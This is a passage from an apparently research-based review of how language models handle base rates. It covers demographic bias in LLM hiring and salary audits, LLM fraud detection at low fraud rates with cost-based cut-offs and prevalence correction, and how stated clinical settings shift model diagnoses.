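*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) found an advantage for men, but in estimated salaries instead of callbacks. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, while the name, title, pronouns and some of the descriptive wording changed. For example, the female version of one résumé described an "understanding" "people manager", and the male version described a "technical" "technical lead". Five models estimated salaries, each prompted once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and prompt, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

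To separate the two kinds of cue, Keita and colleagues swapped the names and the descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four of the models. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A study that changed both kinds of cue at once and attributed the whole gap to gender would have overstated the effect of a name.

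### Why models that learned from text may favour women

The general tilt towards women in the résumé audits does not fit the idea that models simply copy the make-up of each occupation from their training text. If they did, they would favour men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. The disability penalty in the study by Wang and colleagues does not fit either, because it was larger in occupations where disabled workers are more common.

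An experiment on a fully open model suggests that copying explains the differences between occupations in how often the model makes a character a woman, but not the overall frequency. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 to write stories about workers after each stage of its training. The prompts specified an occupation and level of education but no gender. The differences between occupations followed stereotypes throughout, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely. But overall, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of post-training as in the pretrained model, and 3.1 times as high after the last.

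Post-training cannot be the only cause of the high overall share of female characters, because the pretrained model already made characters women more often than US labour statistics would suggest for nearly all of the 84 occupations checked. Word counts in the data for the first post-training stage don't explain the later increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and the text mostly associated the selected occupations with men. The experiment used invented characters rather than applicants, so it shows a model's default when it has almost no information about a person.

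The best evidence on hiring comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared ten pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women and for Black candidates about fivefold, and the disability penalty about two and a half times. But the pretrained models barely responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training also multiplied the weights on qualifications by about 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women therefore grew by only 10 to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the "amplification" in the paper's title comes from models learning to do the task after choosing almost at random.

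The comparison still shows that post-training makes the demographic effects large enough to matter, but it doesn't show why. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention the theory that developers overcorrected for text that favours men. Wang and colleagues found that safety-related training examples for OLMo 3 advocate equality for disabled people less often than for women or racial groups, which fits the pattern but doesn't establish a cause. The trend Gao, Jiang and Yan found is weaker evidence, since successive models also differ in size and pretraining data.

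The task also matters. In one audit, Llama 3.1 8B chose the man in 59% of its decisions about "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". In another, it judged full applications one at a time and gave women slightly more callbacks. Its post-training was the same in both audits, so the difference must come from the task or the setting. The audits differed in country, in how much information they gave the model about the candidates, and in whether the model compared candidates directly, so they cannot show which of these mattered most.

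A model asked what someone would earn may be predicting market pay, which is lower for women than for men in comparable jobs, whereas choosing whom to interview is a decision. This could explain why GPT-4o-mini gave women more callbacks in one audit and lower salaries in another. But when Keita and colleagues kept the descriptive wording the same, the model's salary estimates no longer showed a significant advantage for men.

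The choices are also closely linked to the wording of job advertisements. In the Indian data, individual words explained about half of the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of choosing a woman. That probability was 7.6 percentage points higher when advertisements mentioned career counselling, and lower when they mentioned night shifts or frequent travel. The researchers did not edit the advertisements, so they cannot separate the effect of a word from the effect of the job it describes.

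Wang and colleagues also found direct signs of statistical discrimination. They left work experience off some résumés, which also hid the candidate's general skills. Instruction-tuned models then penalized women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than others whose résumés lacked the same information, as if filling the gap with a lower estimate for the group. The same models gave all three groups more credit for skills that the résumés did show. The researchers could not tell whether the estimates were accurate. A direct test would state the share of suitable applicants in each group and then change it, as Kahneman and Tversky did with engineers and lawyers, but none of these audits did this.

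### What reduces the gaps

In the Japanese study, the researchers told the models to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it. The average advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, as it had to, because the male and female versions were then identical. This confirms that the name caused the gap, but real résumés contain other clues that a name filter would leave in place, such as the wording that changed salaries in the study by Keita and colleagues. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

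Reading a model's explanations is unlikely to reveal the problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) identified 460 model-concept pairs in which the concept significantly affected the model's hiring decisions at some stage of testing. In 70% of these pairs, the model mentioned the concept in fewer than 5% of its responses. Comparing decisions on matched résumés is more reliable.

Adjusting the cut-off can correct how many women a model selects overall, but not which jobs it selects them for. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi set a separate cut-off for each model so that it chose women for exactly half of the advertisements. The models still recommended men and women for different occupations. For women's recommendations to have the same spread across occupations as men's, between 21% and 38% of them, depending on the model, would have had to move to other occupations. The figure for Llama 3.1 was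 about 25%.

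## Detecting payment fraud

Payment fraud is far rarer than the hospital diagnoses and job callbacks in the previous sections, so most of a good detector's alerts can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate payments raises 900 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 900/50,850, or 1.8%.

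The detector has the same likelihood ratio, 18, as the warning sign in the opening example, but fraud there was ten times as common, and 15.4% of the flagged payments were fraudulent. Catching all fraud instead of 90% of it would raise the detector's precision only to 2.0%. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 0.09% of honest payments. Its 95% accuracy is misleading, because a program that never flags anything would classify 99.9% of payments correctly.

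Real rates can be lower still. In the European Economic Area, fraud made up about 0.015% of card payments by number and 0.033% by value in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. At 0.015%, only about one in 370 of the detector's alerts would be correct.

### Language models and transaction tables

In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested six open-weight models on four public datasets. Two contain real payments: European card transactions from 2013 (0.17% fraud) and the IEEE-CIS dataset (3.5%). The other two are simulated: ccFraud (6.0%) and PaySim, a set of mobile money transfers (0.13%). The researchers drew 8,000 test transactions from each dataset, keeping its original fraud rate. The models read up to ten facts about each transaction and gave it a fraud score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a flag.

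Without further guidance, the models did little better than chance. Every model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was between −0.05 and 0.09 on every dataset. The MCC is 0 when flags are unrelated to fraud and 1 when they are perfect.

The number of payments a model flags seems to depend more on how each dataset describes a payment than on a fixed, inflated prior for fraud. Gemma 3 12B caught all 13 frauds in the PaySim sample by flagging nearly everything, but it caught only 1% of the fraud on IEEE-CIS. A model with such a prior would flag too much on both. Many of the columns are also anonymous. The prompt for the European cards consists of entries such as "V14" followed by a number, and general knowledge is of little use in interpreting them.

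Tan and colleagues added past transactions with known outcomes as guidance. They first trained a conventional classifier on the historical data to find the ten most informative features. For each new transaction, the software looks for past ones with the same values in the category features, such as card type, dropping the less important features if nothing matches all of them. Among the matches, it picks the 20 whose numerical features are most similar. It writes each as a sentence ending in "It is a fraud" or "It is not a fraud", then adds the new transaction without a label.

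In one example, GPT-OSS-20B gave a fraudulent $12 purchase a score of 2, partly because Gmail is a reputable email provider. After reading the retrieved transactions, it gave a score of 4, noting that most of the similar purchases with a Gmail address and a credit card were frauds.

The table shows the MCC for three of the language models and for three conventional models trained on the historical data. TabM is a recent neural network for tabular data.

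| System | European cards | ccFraud | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B with examples | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B alone | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B with examples | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with examples | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
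| Random Forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The examples helped every model on every dataset, and some language models overtook Random Forest or XGBoost, but none beat the best conventional model on any dataset. The results for European cards and PaySim are imprecise because those samples contained only about 14 and 13 frauds. PaySim's account balances also partly reveal which transactions are fraudulent, and the researchers advise relying more on the other datasets.

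### Do the examples change the class ratio?

The share of fraud in the retrieved examples can be very different from the share in the population. The base rate in PaySim was 0.13%, but the examples retrieved for 11 of the 13 PaySim frauds were all fraudulent, and those for the other two were all legitimate. With examples, every language model caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), the same number it would have caught by matching its examples.

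However, this departure from the base rate is useful. The software draws the examples from a pool with the real fraud rate, so a high share of frauds among the past payments most similar to a new one is evidence that the new one is also fraudulent. If 15 of the 20 most similar payments were frauds, 75% is a reasonable first estimate for the new payment. The conventional nearest-neighbours method works this way.

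Gemma 3 12B relied mainly on the share of fraud among the examples, while Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B also compared individual features. This extra reasoning made results worse on PaySim, where Qwen3-14B flagged roughly 170 legitimate payments while catching 11 frauds, and Gemma flagged only about seven legitimate payments. Gemma had no such advantage on IEEE-CIS, where similar payments more often have different outcomes.

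It is unclear how much the language model adds beyond counting the fraud labels among the 20 examples. Tan and colleagues did not compare their system with a simple vote among those examples, or report results for examples with the same share of fraud but no similarity to the payment. The second comparison matters because the mix of labels in a prompt can sway a model even when the examples are uninformative, a bias that a later section covers.

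When a prompt includes a fixed set of examples, their ratio of fraudulent to honest transactions is unrelated to the case being judged. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models could find money laundering in simulated bank transfers, of which 0.12% were illicit. One version of the prompt included eight illicit examples and four honest ones. All seven models caught a smaller share of the laundering with these examples than without them, although copying the ratio should have made them flag more transfers. Most had already flagged nearly everything without examples, so they had little room to flag more.

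The same experiment shows how a test set's base rate can inflate a detector's measured precision. The researchers kept all the illicit transfers and only two legitimate ones for each. Flagging everything has a precision of 33.3% on that set and 0.12% on the full data. The models' precision on the full data, estimated by weighting each legitimate transfer to account for those left out, was between 0.94 and 1.03 times that of flagging everything. These results are weak evidence about the models' ability, though, because the prompts never specified which transfer to judge, and some didn't include it.

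### A wrong prior or unread evidence

A detector that raises too many false alarms may have too high a prior for fraud, or it may be unable to tell fraud from honest payments. Its detection and false-alarm rates help to distinguish these causes. Suppose a model's fraud scores follow one bell curve for honest payments and another of equal width for fraudulent ones. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the model separates the two classes. This distance, called d′ in signal detection theory, equals the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. A wrong prior moves the cut-off for flagging a payment but leaves d′ unchanged.

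The rates come from two studies. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real online orders from a payment company, 9.6% of them fraudulent. *SCAMNET* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues) used shopping websites, some of which take money for goods that never arrive. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

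| System | Fraud flagged | Honest cases flagged | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Card orders** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 27.6% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 79.4% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 42.5% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| **Shopping websites** | | | |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 99.2% | 71.7% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 38.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 91.3% | 11.2% | 2.6 |
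| GPT-4, two examples | 68.9% | 1.5% | 2.7 |
| ScamNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 5.2 |

On the card orders, the untrained models flagged fraudulent and honest orders almost equally often. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "calibration gap", arguing that the models detect relevant signals but lack the experience to weigh them against a threshold. A misplaced threshold cannot be the main cause. A model that could recognize fraud but had too low a threshold would flag many honest orders, but it would still flag a clearly larger share of the fraudulent ones. A flag from GPT-4.1 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so it barely changes the probability of fraud at any base rate. A more plausible explanation is that the models give the signals the wrong weights.

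The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts on 4,900 orders. This raised its likelihood ratio from 1.06 to 4.3, which correcting the prior could not have done. But nearly half of the training orders were fraudulent, so the model may have learned a cut-off that is too low for ordinary payments. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, the trained model's precision would be 0.4%, compared with 31% in the test.

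GPT-4's results on shopping websites look like the opposite case. Giving it one fraudulent and one honest example cut its false alarms from 11.2% to 1.5% and its detection rate from 91% to 69%, while its separation (d′) barely changed. GPT-4 could already tell the sites apart, and the examples mainly made it more cautious about flagging them. Calculating d′ this way assumes bell curves, so small differences mean little, but the contrast with GPT-4.1 on card orders is very large. The type of data should also matter, since websites are mostly text and payment records are mostly codes and numbers.

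ScamNet is Llama 3 8B further trained on about 19,000 labelled sites. On 2,263 newer sites, it caught 96% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the honest ones. Without that training, Llama 3 8B caught 85% and wrongly flagged 26%. The paper highlights an improvement in detection from 22% to 96%, but the 22% is the detection rate of Beyond Phish, an earlier neural network. Fraudulent sites made up 45% of ScamNet's training set and only 15% of the newer test set. This mismatch did little harm because ScamNet separates the two classes so well that few sites are close enough to the cut-off for the prior to matter.

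Conventional models can also have a wrong prior, sometimes by design. Tan and colleagues gave fraud extra weight when training Random Forest and XGBoost so that the two classes counted equally, which makes the models classify payments as if about half were fraudulent. On ccFraud, XGBoost caught 92% of the fraud with a precision of 32%, while Gemma 3 12B with examples caught 59% with a precision of 60%. Gemma has the higher MCC, but XGBoost separates the classes better, with a d′ of about 2.6 against 2.2. With a higher cut-off, XGBoost might have had a higher MCC than Gemma.

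Newer language models still make many false alarms. In *FraudSMSWalker* (2026), models including Qwen3.6-Plus judged text messages and the web pages linked in them. They often treated an ordinary login form, payment box or order query as proof of a scam. They also reached many correct verdicts without adequate evidence, so part of their high detection rate came from a tendency to answer "fraud". The models may both overestimate how common fraud is and misread ordinary page features as evidence of it. Lowering their prior for fraud would not correct the second error.

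Researchers rarely publish what is needed to measure the prior directly. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found none that reported calibration, so it is unknown whether a score of 4 out of 5 corresponds to a 5% or a 50% chance of fraud. The survey has a single author and includes little on fraud detection inside banks, which seldom publish their methods. Gabani also found no source that gave a clear time per decision, but the current version of the paper by Tan and colleagues gives about 1.2 to 1.4 seconds for Gemma 3 12B with examples and 11 to 14 seconds for Qwen3-14B, not counting retrieval.

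A language model can also build a detector instead of acting as one. In *SAGE*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) had language models examine a fraud dataset, write the code for a conventional classifier and revise it over several rounds. The classifier is trained on local records, so it can learn the local base rate, and the system can also adjust the classifier's cut-off.

### Setting the cut-off from costs

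Once a detector gives usable probabilities, the best cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs $5 and a missed fraud costs $200, the cut-off for blocking a payment is a fraud probability of 5/205, or 2.4%. This assumes that blocking stops the fraud and that correct decisions cost nothing. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that replaces each cost with the difference in value between the right and wrong decision. The cut-off can also vary by payment, rising to 5/25, or 20%, if a missed fraud would cost only $20.

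Only 1.8% of alerts from the detector at the start of this section are correct, which is below the 2.4% cut-off. Acting on every alert would prevent $180,000 of fraud but cost $249,750 in false alarms. With the same costs, the alerts become worth acting on when the fraud rate exceeds about 0.14%.

A low cut-off makes a wrong prior especially expensive. Suppose a model interprets this detector's alerts correctly but starts from a 30% prior. It gives a flagged payment an 88.5% probability of fraud and an unflagged one 4.3%. Both exceed the 2.4% cut-off, so the model would block all million payments, and false alarms would cost about $5 million. Correcting the prior to 0.1% lowers the probabilities to 1.8% and 0.01%, and the model would then block no payments.

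### Recovering the fraud rate from the flags

Prior correction requires the true fraud rate, which a company may not know. The share of payments that a detector flags is a poor substitute. In the example, it is 5.1%, about 50 times the true rate. But if the company knows how often the detector misses fraud and how often it flags legitimate payments, it can estimate the true rate from the share flagged.

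Sensitivity is the share of fraud the detector catches, and specificity is the share of honest payments it leaves alone. The flags consist of caught frauds and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × fraud rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate)

Solving for the fraud rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which takes its name from a 1978 paper:

fraud rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

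In the example, the formula gives (0.05085 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00085/0.85, or exactly 0.1%. Researchers have recently revived the formula for language models that grade other systems' answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Both papers estimate the error rates from a sample with known labels.

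For rare events, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the company assumes a specificity of 95.1% instead of 95%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.22%. If it assumes 94.9%, the estimate is negative. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only to 0.11%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly finds that false positives dominate the error when a language model measures the prevalence of rare content.

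Measuring a specificity of 95% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 180,000 honest payments with known outcomes. A random sample of that size would contain about 180 frauds, and counting them would give the fraud rate to within about 15%. For very rare events, the formula is therefore seldom better than a direct count, unless the company already knows the specificity from other data.

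Correcting the flag rate for false alarms works better when the class is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, and estimated its specificity at 96.8% from 94 dissimilar pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable if a third of pairs are similar, but too large for card fraud, which is much rarer. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals and set the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate was below the estimated false-alarm rate.

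The formula also becomes unstable when flags carry little information, meaning that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For GPT-4.1 on the card orders, this quantity is 0.014, so the formula would magnify any error in the flag rate about 70 times. If a detector flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), no adjustment can recover the true rate.

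Even a working formula assumes that the error rates stay the same in the new population. This assumption holds under label shift but not if fraudsters change their methods. A later section explains other techniques, which estimate new class frequencies from a model's outputs without labels from the new setting.

### When a language model supplies the labels

False positives also distort tests of other models when a language model supplies the labels. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for radiology, where researchers use language models to extract diagnoses from written reports. They generated 10,000 artificial cases, gave the labels a sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%, and scored diagnostic models against those labels.

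At 10% prevalence, 1,000 of 10,000 cases have the disease. Labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity mark all 1,000 as positive, along with 900 healthy cases. A perfect diagnostic model agrees with only 1,000 of these 1,900 positive labels, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. At 30% prevalence, labels with the same sensitivity and specificity make it appear to be 81%. The paper's abstract links the 53% figure to a specificity of 95%, but its results section gives 90%, which matches the calculation. A specificity of 95% would give an apparent sensitivity of 69%.

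A perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the labels, so it falls as the class becomes rarer. If 0.1% of payments were fraudulent and the labels used as the answer key had 95% specificity, a perfect fraud detector would appear to catch only 2% of the fraud.

For a more realistic diagnostic model with 95% sensitivity and specificity, every simulated estimate of sensitivity was too low once the labels' specificity fell below 95% at 10% prevalence, or below 93% at 30% prevalence. The simulation assumes these error rates and doesn't measure how often language models make such errors. It also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. If both got the same difficult cases wrong, the diagnostic model would look better than it does in the simulation.

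### Scoring a detector at the right base rate

A test set with too many positive cases can make a detector look useful in a setting where it is not. Flores and colleagues propose adjusting the evaluation itself. Their proposal concerns clinical models, but the calculation is the same for fraud. Let π₀ be the share of positive cases in the test set and π the share where people will use the model. The adjustment has two parts:

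- Each positive test case counts π/π₀ times, and each negative one (1 − π)/(1 − π₀) times.
- Prior correction moves the model's probabilities from π₀ to π before the cut-off is applied.

The first part makes the test set resemble the new population, and the second adjusts the model's predictions for the new base rate. The share of correct decisions after both steps is the "prior-adjusted maximum accuracy". A related measure, prior-adjusted net benefit, also weights the two kinds of error by their costs and sets the cut-off from those costs. Both measures assume label shift and probabilities that were meaningful at the original base rate.

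The new base rate is often uncertain, so Flores and colleagues average the cost-weighted results over a range of plausible rates, whose limits the user must choose. This leads to an adjusted version of the log score, a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the true outcome. The adjusted score penalizes poor calibration as well as poor ranking, whereas AUC measures only ranking. It also avoids accuracy's dependence on a single base rate.

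With costs of $5 and $200, the trained Qwen3-8B's verdicts are useful only when between about 0.6% and 3.8% of orders are fraudulent. At lower rates, even the orders it flags are too unlikely to be fraudulent to justify blocking them, and at higher rates, even the orders it clears are risky enough to block. The test set's fraud rate of 9.6% and the 0.1% in the example of a million payments are both outside this range, so at either rate the best policy would be to ignore the model.

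However, reweighting an old test set cannot account for new kinds of fraud. Beyond Phish caught 90% of fraudulent shops in data collected from 2018 to 2021, but only 22% of those that Bitaab and colleagues collected in 2024. A change in how common fraudulent shops are would not, alone, have lowered the detection rate.

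## Telling the model where it is working

Someone who sees only a model's written answers, and so cannot rescale its probabilities, can describe the setting in the prompt and leave the adjustment to the model. A doctor might mention that the patient is in intensive care, and a bank might state what share of its payments are fraudulent. For this to work, the model must give the right weight to the base rate, which it has to infer from the setting if the prompt doesn't state it.

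### Radiology cases in three settings

In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (2025), Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, 322 cases from a monthly quiz in the journal *Radiology*. The model received each patient's history and the published image captions, but not the images. It listed the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives, and a radiologist and a trainee judged whether its answers were correct.

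The model answered every case under three prompts, each in a separate session. The first gave it only the role of a physician. The second added that this was a quiz for radiologists, in which rare diseases, rare forms of common diseases, newly described diseases and deceptive look-alikes were more likely than typical cases. The third described it as an experienced primary care physician examining a patient at its clinic.

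| Setting in the prompt | Correct disease among the three | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 57.8% |
| Radiology quiz | 70.2% | 60.2% |
| Primary care | 59.9% | 52.8% |

The quiz prompt gained 17 cases overall. Nine of these came from the two alternatives, and the gain of eight in first diagnoses could be due to chance. The primary care prompt lost 16 cases, all of them in first diagnoses.

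In case 85, a woman with an intrauterine device had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. When the prompt gave no setting, the model ranked pelvic inflammatory disease with an abscess first, followed by diverticulitis and colorectal cancer. Under the quiz prompt, it ranked actinomycosis first and kept the other two. Under the primary care prompt, it again ranked pelvic inflammatory disease first.

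Bayes' rule can justify such a switch even though the findings stay the same. Suppose the findings are 10 times as probable under actinomycosis as under pelvic inflammatory disease. If pelvic inflammatory disease is 100 times as common, it is still the better answer by 10 to 1. But in a quiz where the two appear equally often, actinomycosis is the better answer by 10 to 1.

The fall to 59.9% is what we would expect from a sound reasoner. The patients came from a quiz, so the primary care setting was false, and anyone who believed it should have favoured common diseases and missed more of the rare ones. In another case, the model correctly ranked a glomus tumour of the breast first when the prompt gave no setting. When the prompt specified primary care, the tumour disappeared from the model's list, which now included fibroadenoma and breast cancer. If accuracy had not fallen, that would have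 suggested the model was ignoring the setting. Fukushima and colleagues compare the false setting to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, but the fall follows from Bayes' rule without any corruption.

The experiment tested one model, with one run per prompt. All the cases had been published, so the model may have seen the answers in training, and mentioning a radiology quiz could have helped it recall them. The quiz prompt also pointed directly to rare diseases, so the gain does not show that the model can infer what a quiz implies. The primary care prompt changed the model's role as well as the setting, and a model imitating a generalist might name fewer specialist diagnoses regardless of what it assumes about the patients. A stronger test would add real primary care patients, for whom the primary care prompt should improve the model's diagnoses and the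 quiz prompt should worsen them.

Any addition to the prompt might have changed some answers. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), irrelevant but plausible additions changed Gemini's diagnosis in 40% of the altered scenarios and ChatGPT's in 30%. This sensitivity could explain part of the loss under the primary care prompt, but it does not explain the gain under the quiz prompt well.

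An earlier experiment with geography found a similar pattern. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini Ultra model 52 questions about patients with these diseases. It answered 46.8% correctly from symptoms alone and 61.5% when also given the patient's location, risk factors, age and sex. Changing the location to San Francisco, where the diseases are unlikely, lowered accuracy. The loss was smallest when the prompt contained both the full symptoms and the risk factors. This is expected, because a change of prior alters the top answer less often when the other evidence strongly favours one disease.

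### Textbook problems

These experiments show that models adjust in the right direction, but not whether they adjust by the right amount. Measuring the amount requires a stated base rate. Most experiments on base-rate neglect in people have given participants the base rate and the strength of the evidence and asked them to combine the two, a task that *Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses* likens to an algebra word problem.

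Large models do fairly well on classic questions from psychology. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 of them, asking each question 100 times. Ten questions concerned beliefs, and one of those tested base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Smaller and older models did worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mostly rational answers to five and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor helped only modestly.

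Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models are more rational because more data and computing power help them identify statistical truths. But these are famous questions, and the pattern would be the same if larger models were just better at remembering published answers. GPT-4 may also have remembered the answer when it correctly gave 2% for a classroom problem that included the base rate.

A model can also handle probabilities consistently while having the wrong base rate. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had GPT-5 take on the age, gender, education and region of 553 Americans from an earlier study. It then judged the same kinds of events as they had, such as Joe Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri in 2020. GPT-5 sometimes gave a combination of two events a higher probability than one of the events alone, which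 is impossible, but it never rated the combination above both individual events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite nearly always added up to 100%. People broke these rules more often and in more ways. But following these rules doesn't make a probability accurate. A reasoner who puts fraud at 30% and honest payments at 70% is consistent, but badly wrong where 1% of payments are fraudulent.

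### Changing the stated rate in an unfamiliar task

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, varied a stated base rate, as Kahneman and Tversky did with engineers and lawyers, but used texts that models are unlikely to have seen, including students' unpublished chat messages and articles from a local newspaper. Six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each tested before and after post-training, judged whether a human or an AI had written each German text. Each model was told in the prompt that AI had written about 20% or about 80% of the texts in the study. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 0.25 to 4, so the odds a model gives to "AI" should rise 16-fold for every text, even if the model judges the texts badly, as most of these models did.

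Before post-training, all six models adjusted too little, multiplying the odds by an average of 1.2 to 4.1. After post-training, five adjusted too much, multiplying the odds by 39 to about 56,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still adjusted too little, multiplying them by 3.4.

The wording of the sentence also mattered. When it named the human share first, the factor for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from about 42,000 to about 270. Both factors are far too large. For a text that offers no clue, the answer should rise from 20% to 80%, but a factor of 270 would raise it to almost 99%.

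Part of this overreaction occurs because post-trained models generally give extreme answer probabilities, as the census tasks also showed. In Laubrock's experiment, post-training made the models react more strongly to the texts as well as to the stated rate, so shrinking all the log odds would remove some of the excess. However, no single correction can undo the error, because the factor varied considerably from text to text after post-training. Before post-training, it was nearly the same for every text, as it should be. Laubrock tested the stated rate only on these small models and did not let them reason before answering. Larger models, or models that reason first, may do better.

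Tests that put base rates in a more realistic story are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Across 420 sessions per model, the second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule implied from each model's own figures.

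This is weak evidence that the models weight base rates correctly. In at least 99% of sessions, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, whoever performed the surgery would have to be the doctor, whatever the prior. The order of the questions also affected the estimates, which it should not do under Bayes' rule. Claude's second estimate was 100% in all 210 sessions that began with the questions about surgery, but the median was 95% when those questions came last.

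Poker offers a better test because the deck determines how common each kind of hand is. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 estimates from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player games and found severe base-rate neglect. The model also underweighted the opponent's actions. Its estimates were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's play implied together. The study covers one older model in one game, but the model had to work out the base rate from the situation, as it would in most real work, instead of reading it in a sentence.

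General advice to think about base rates does not seem to help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts for predicting events and found no significant benefit from one called "Base Rate First". A "Bayesian Reasoning" prompt made forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.03. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgment questions that included base-rate problems. None of these prompts told the model the base rate.

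### A setting, a number or a local statistic

Describing the setting is the most practical option when there are many possible answers. No hospital could list the local rate of every disease that might appear on a scan, but it can say what kind of patients it treats. The model then has to estimate the rates itself. If its assumptions about who visits a primary care clinic are wrong, an accurate description can make its answers worse. The description can also be too broad, since two clinics of the same type may see very different patients.

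When the prompt gives the base rate as a number, the model does not need to have learned it. This suits two-class tasks such as fraud detection, where one number is enough. The model may still give the number too much or too little weight, as in Laubrock's experiment. A user can check for this by changing the stated rate on a sample of cases and comparing the resulting change in the model's odds with the change in the prior odds. This check requires probabilities from the model but no labelled cases.

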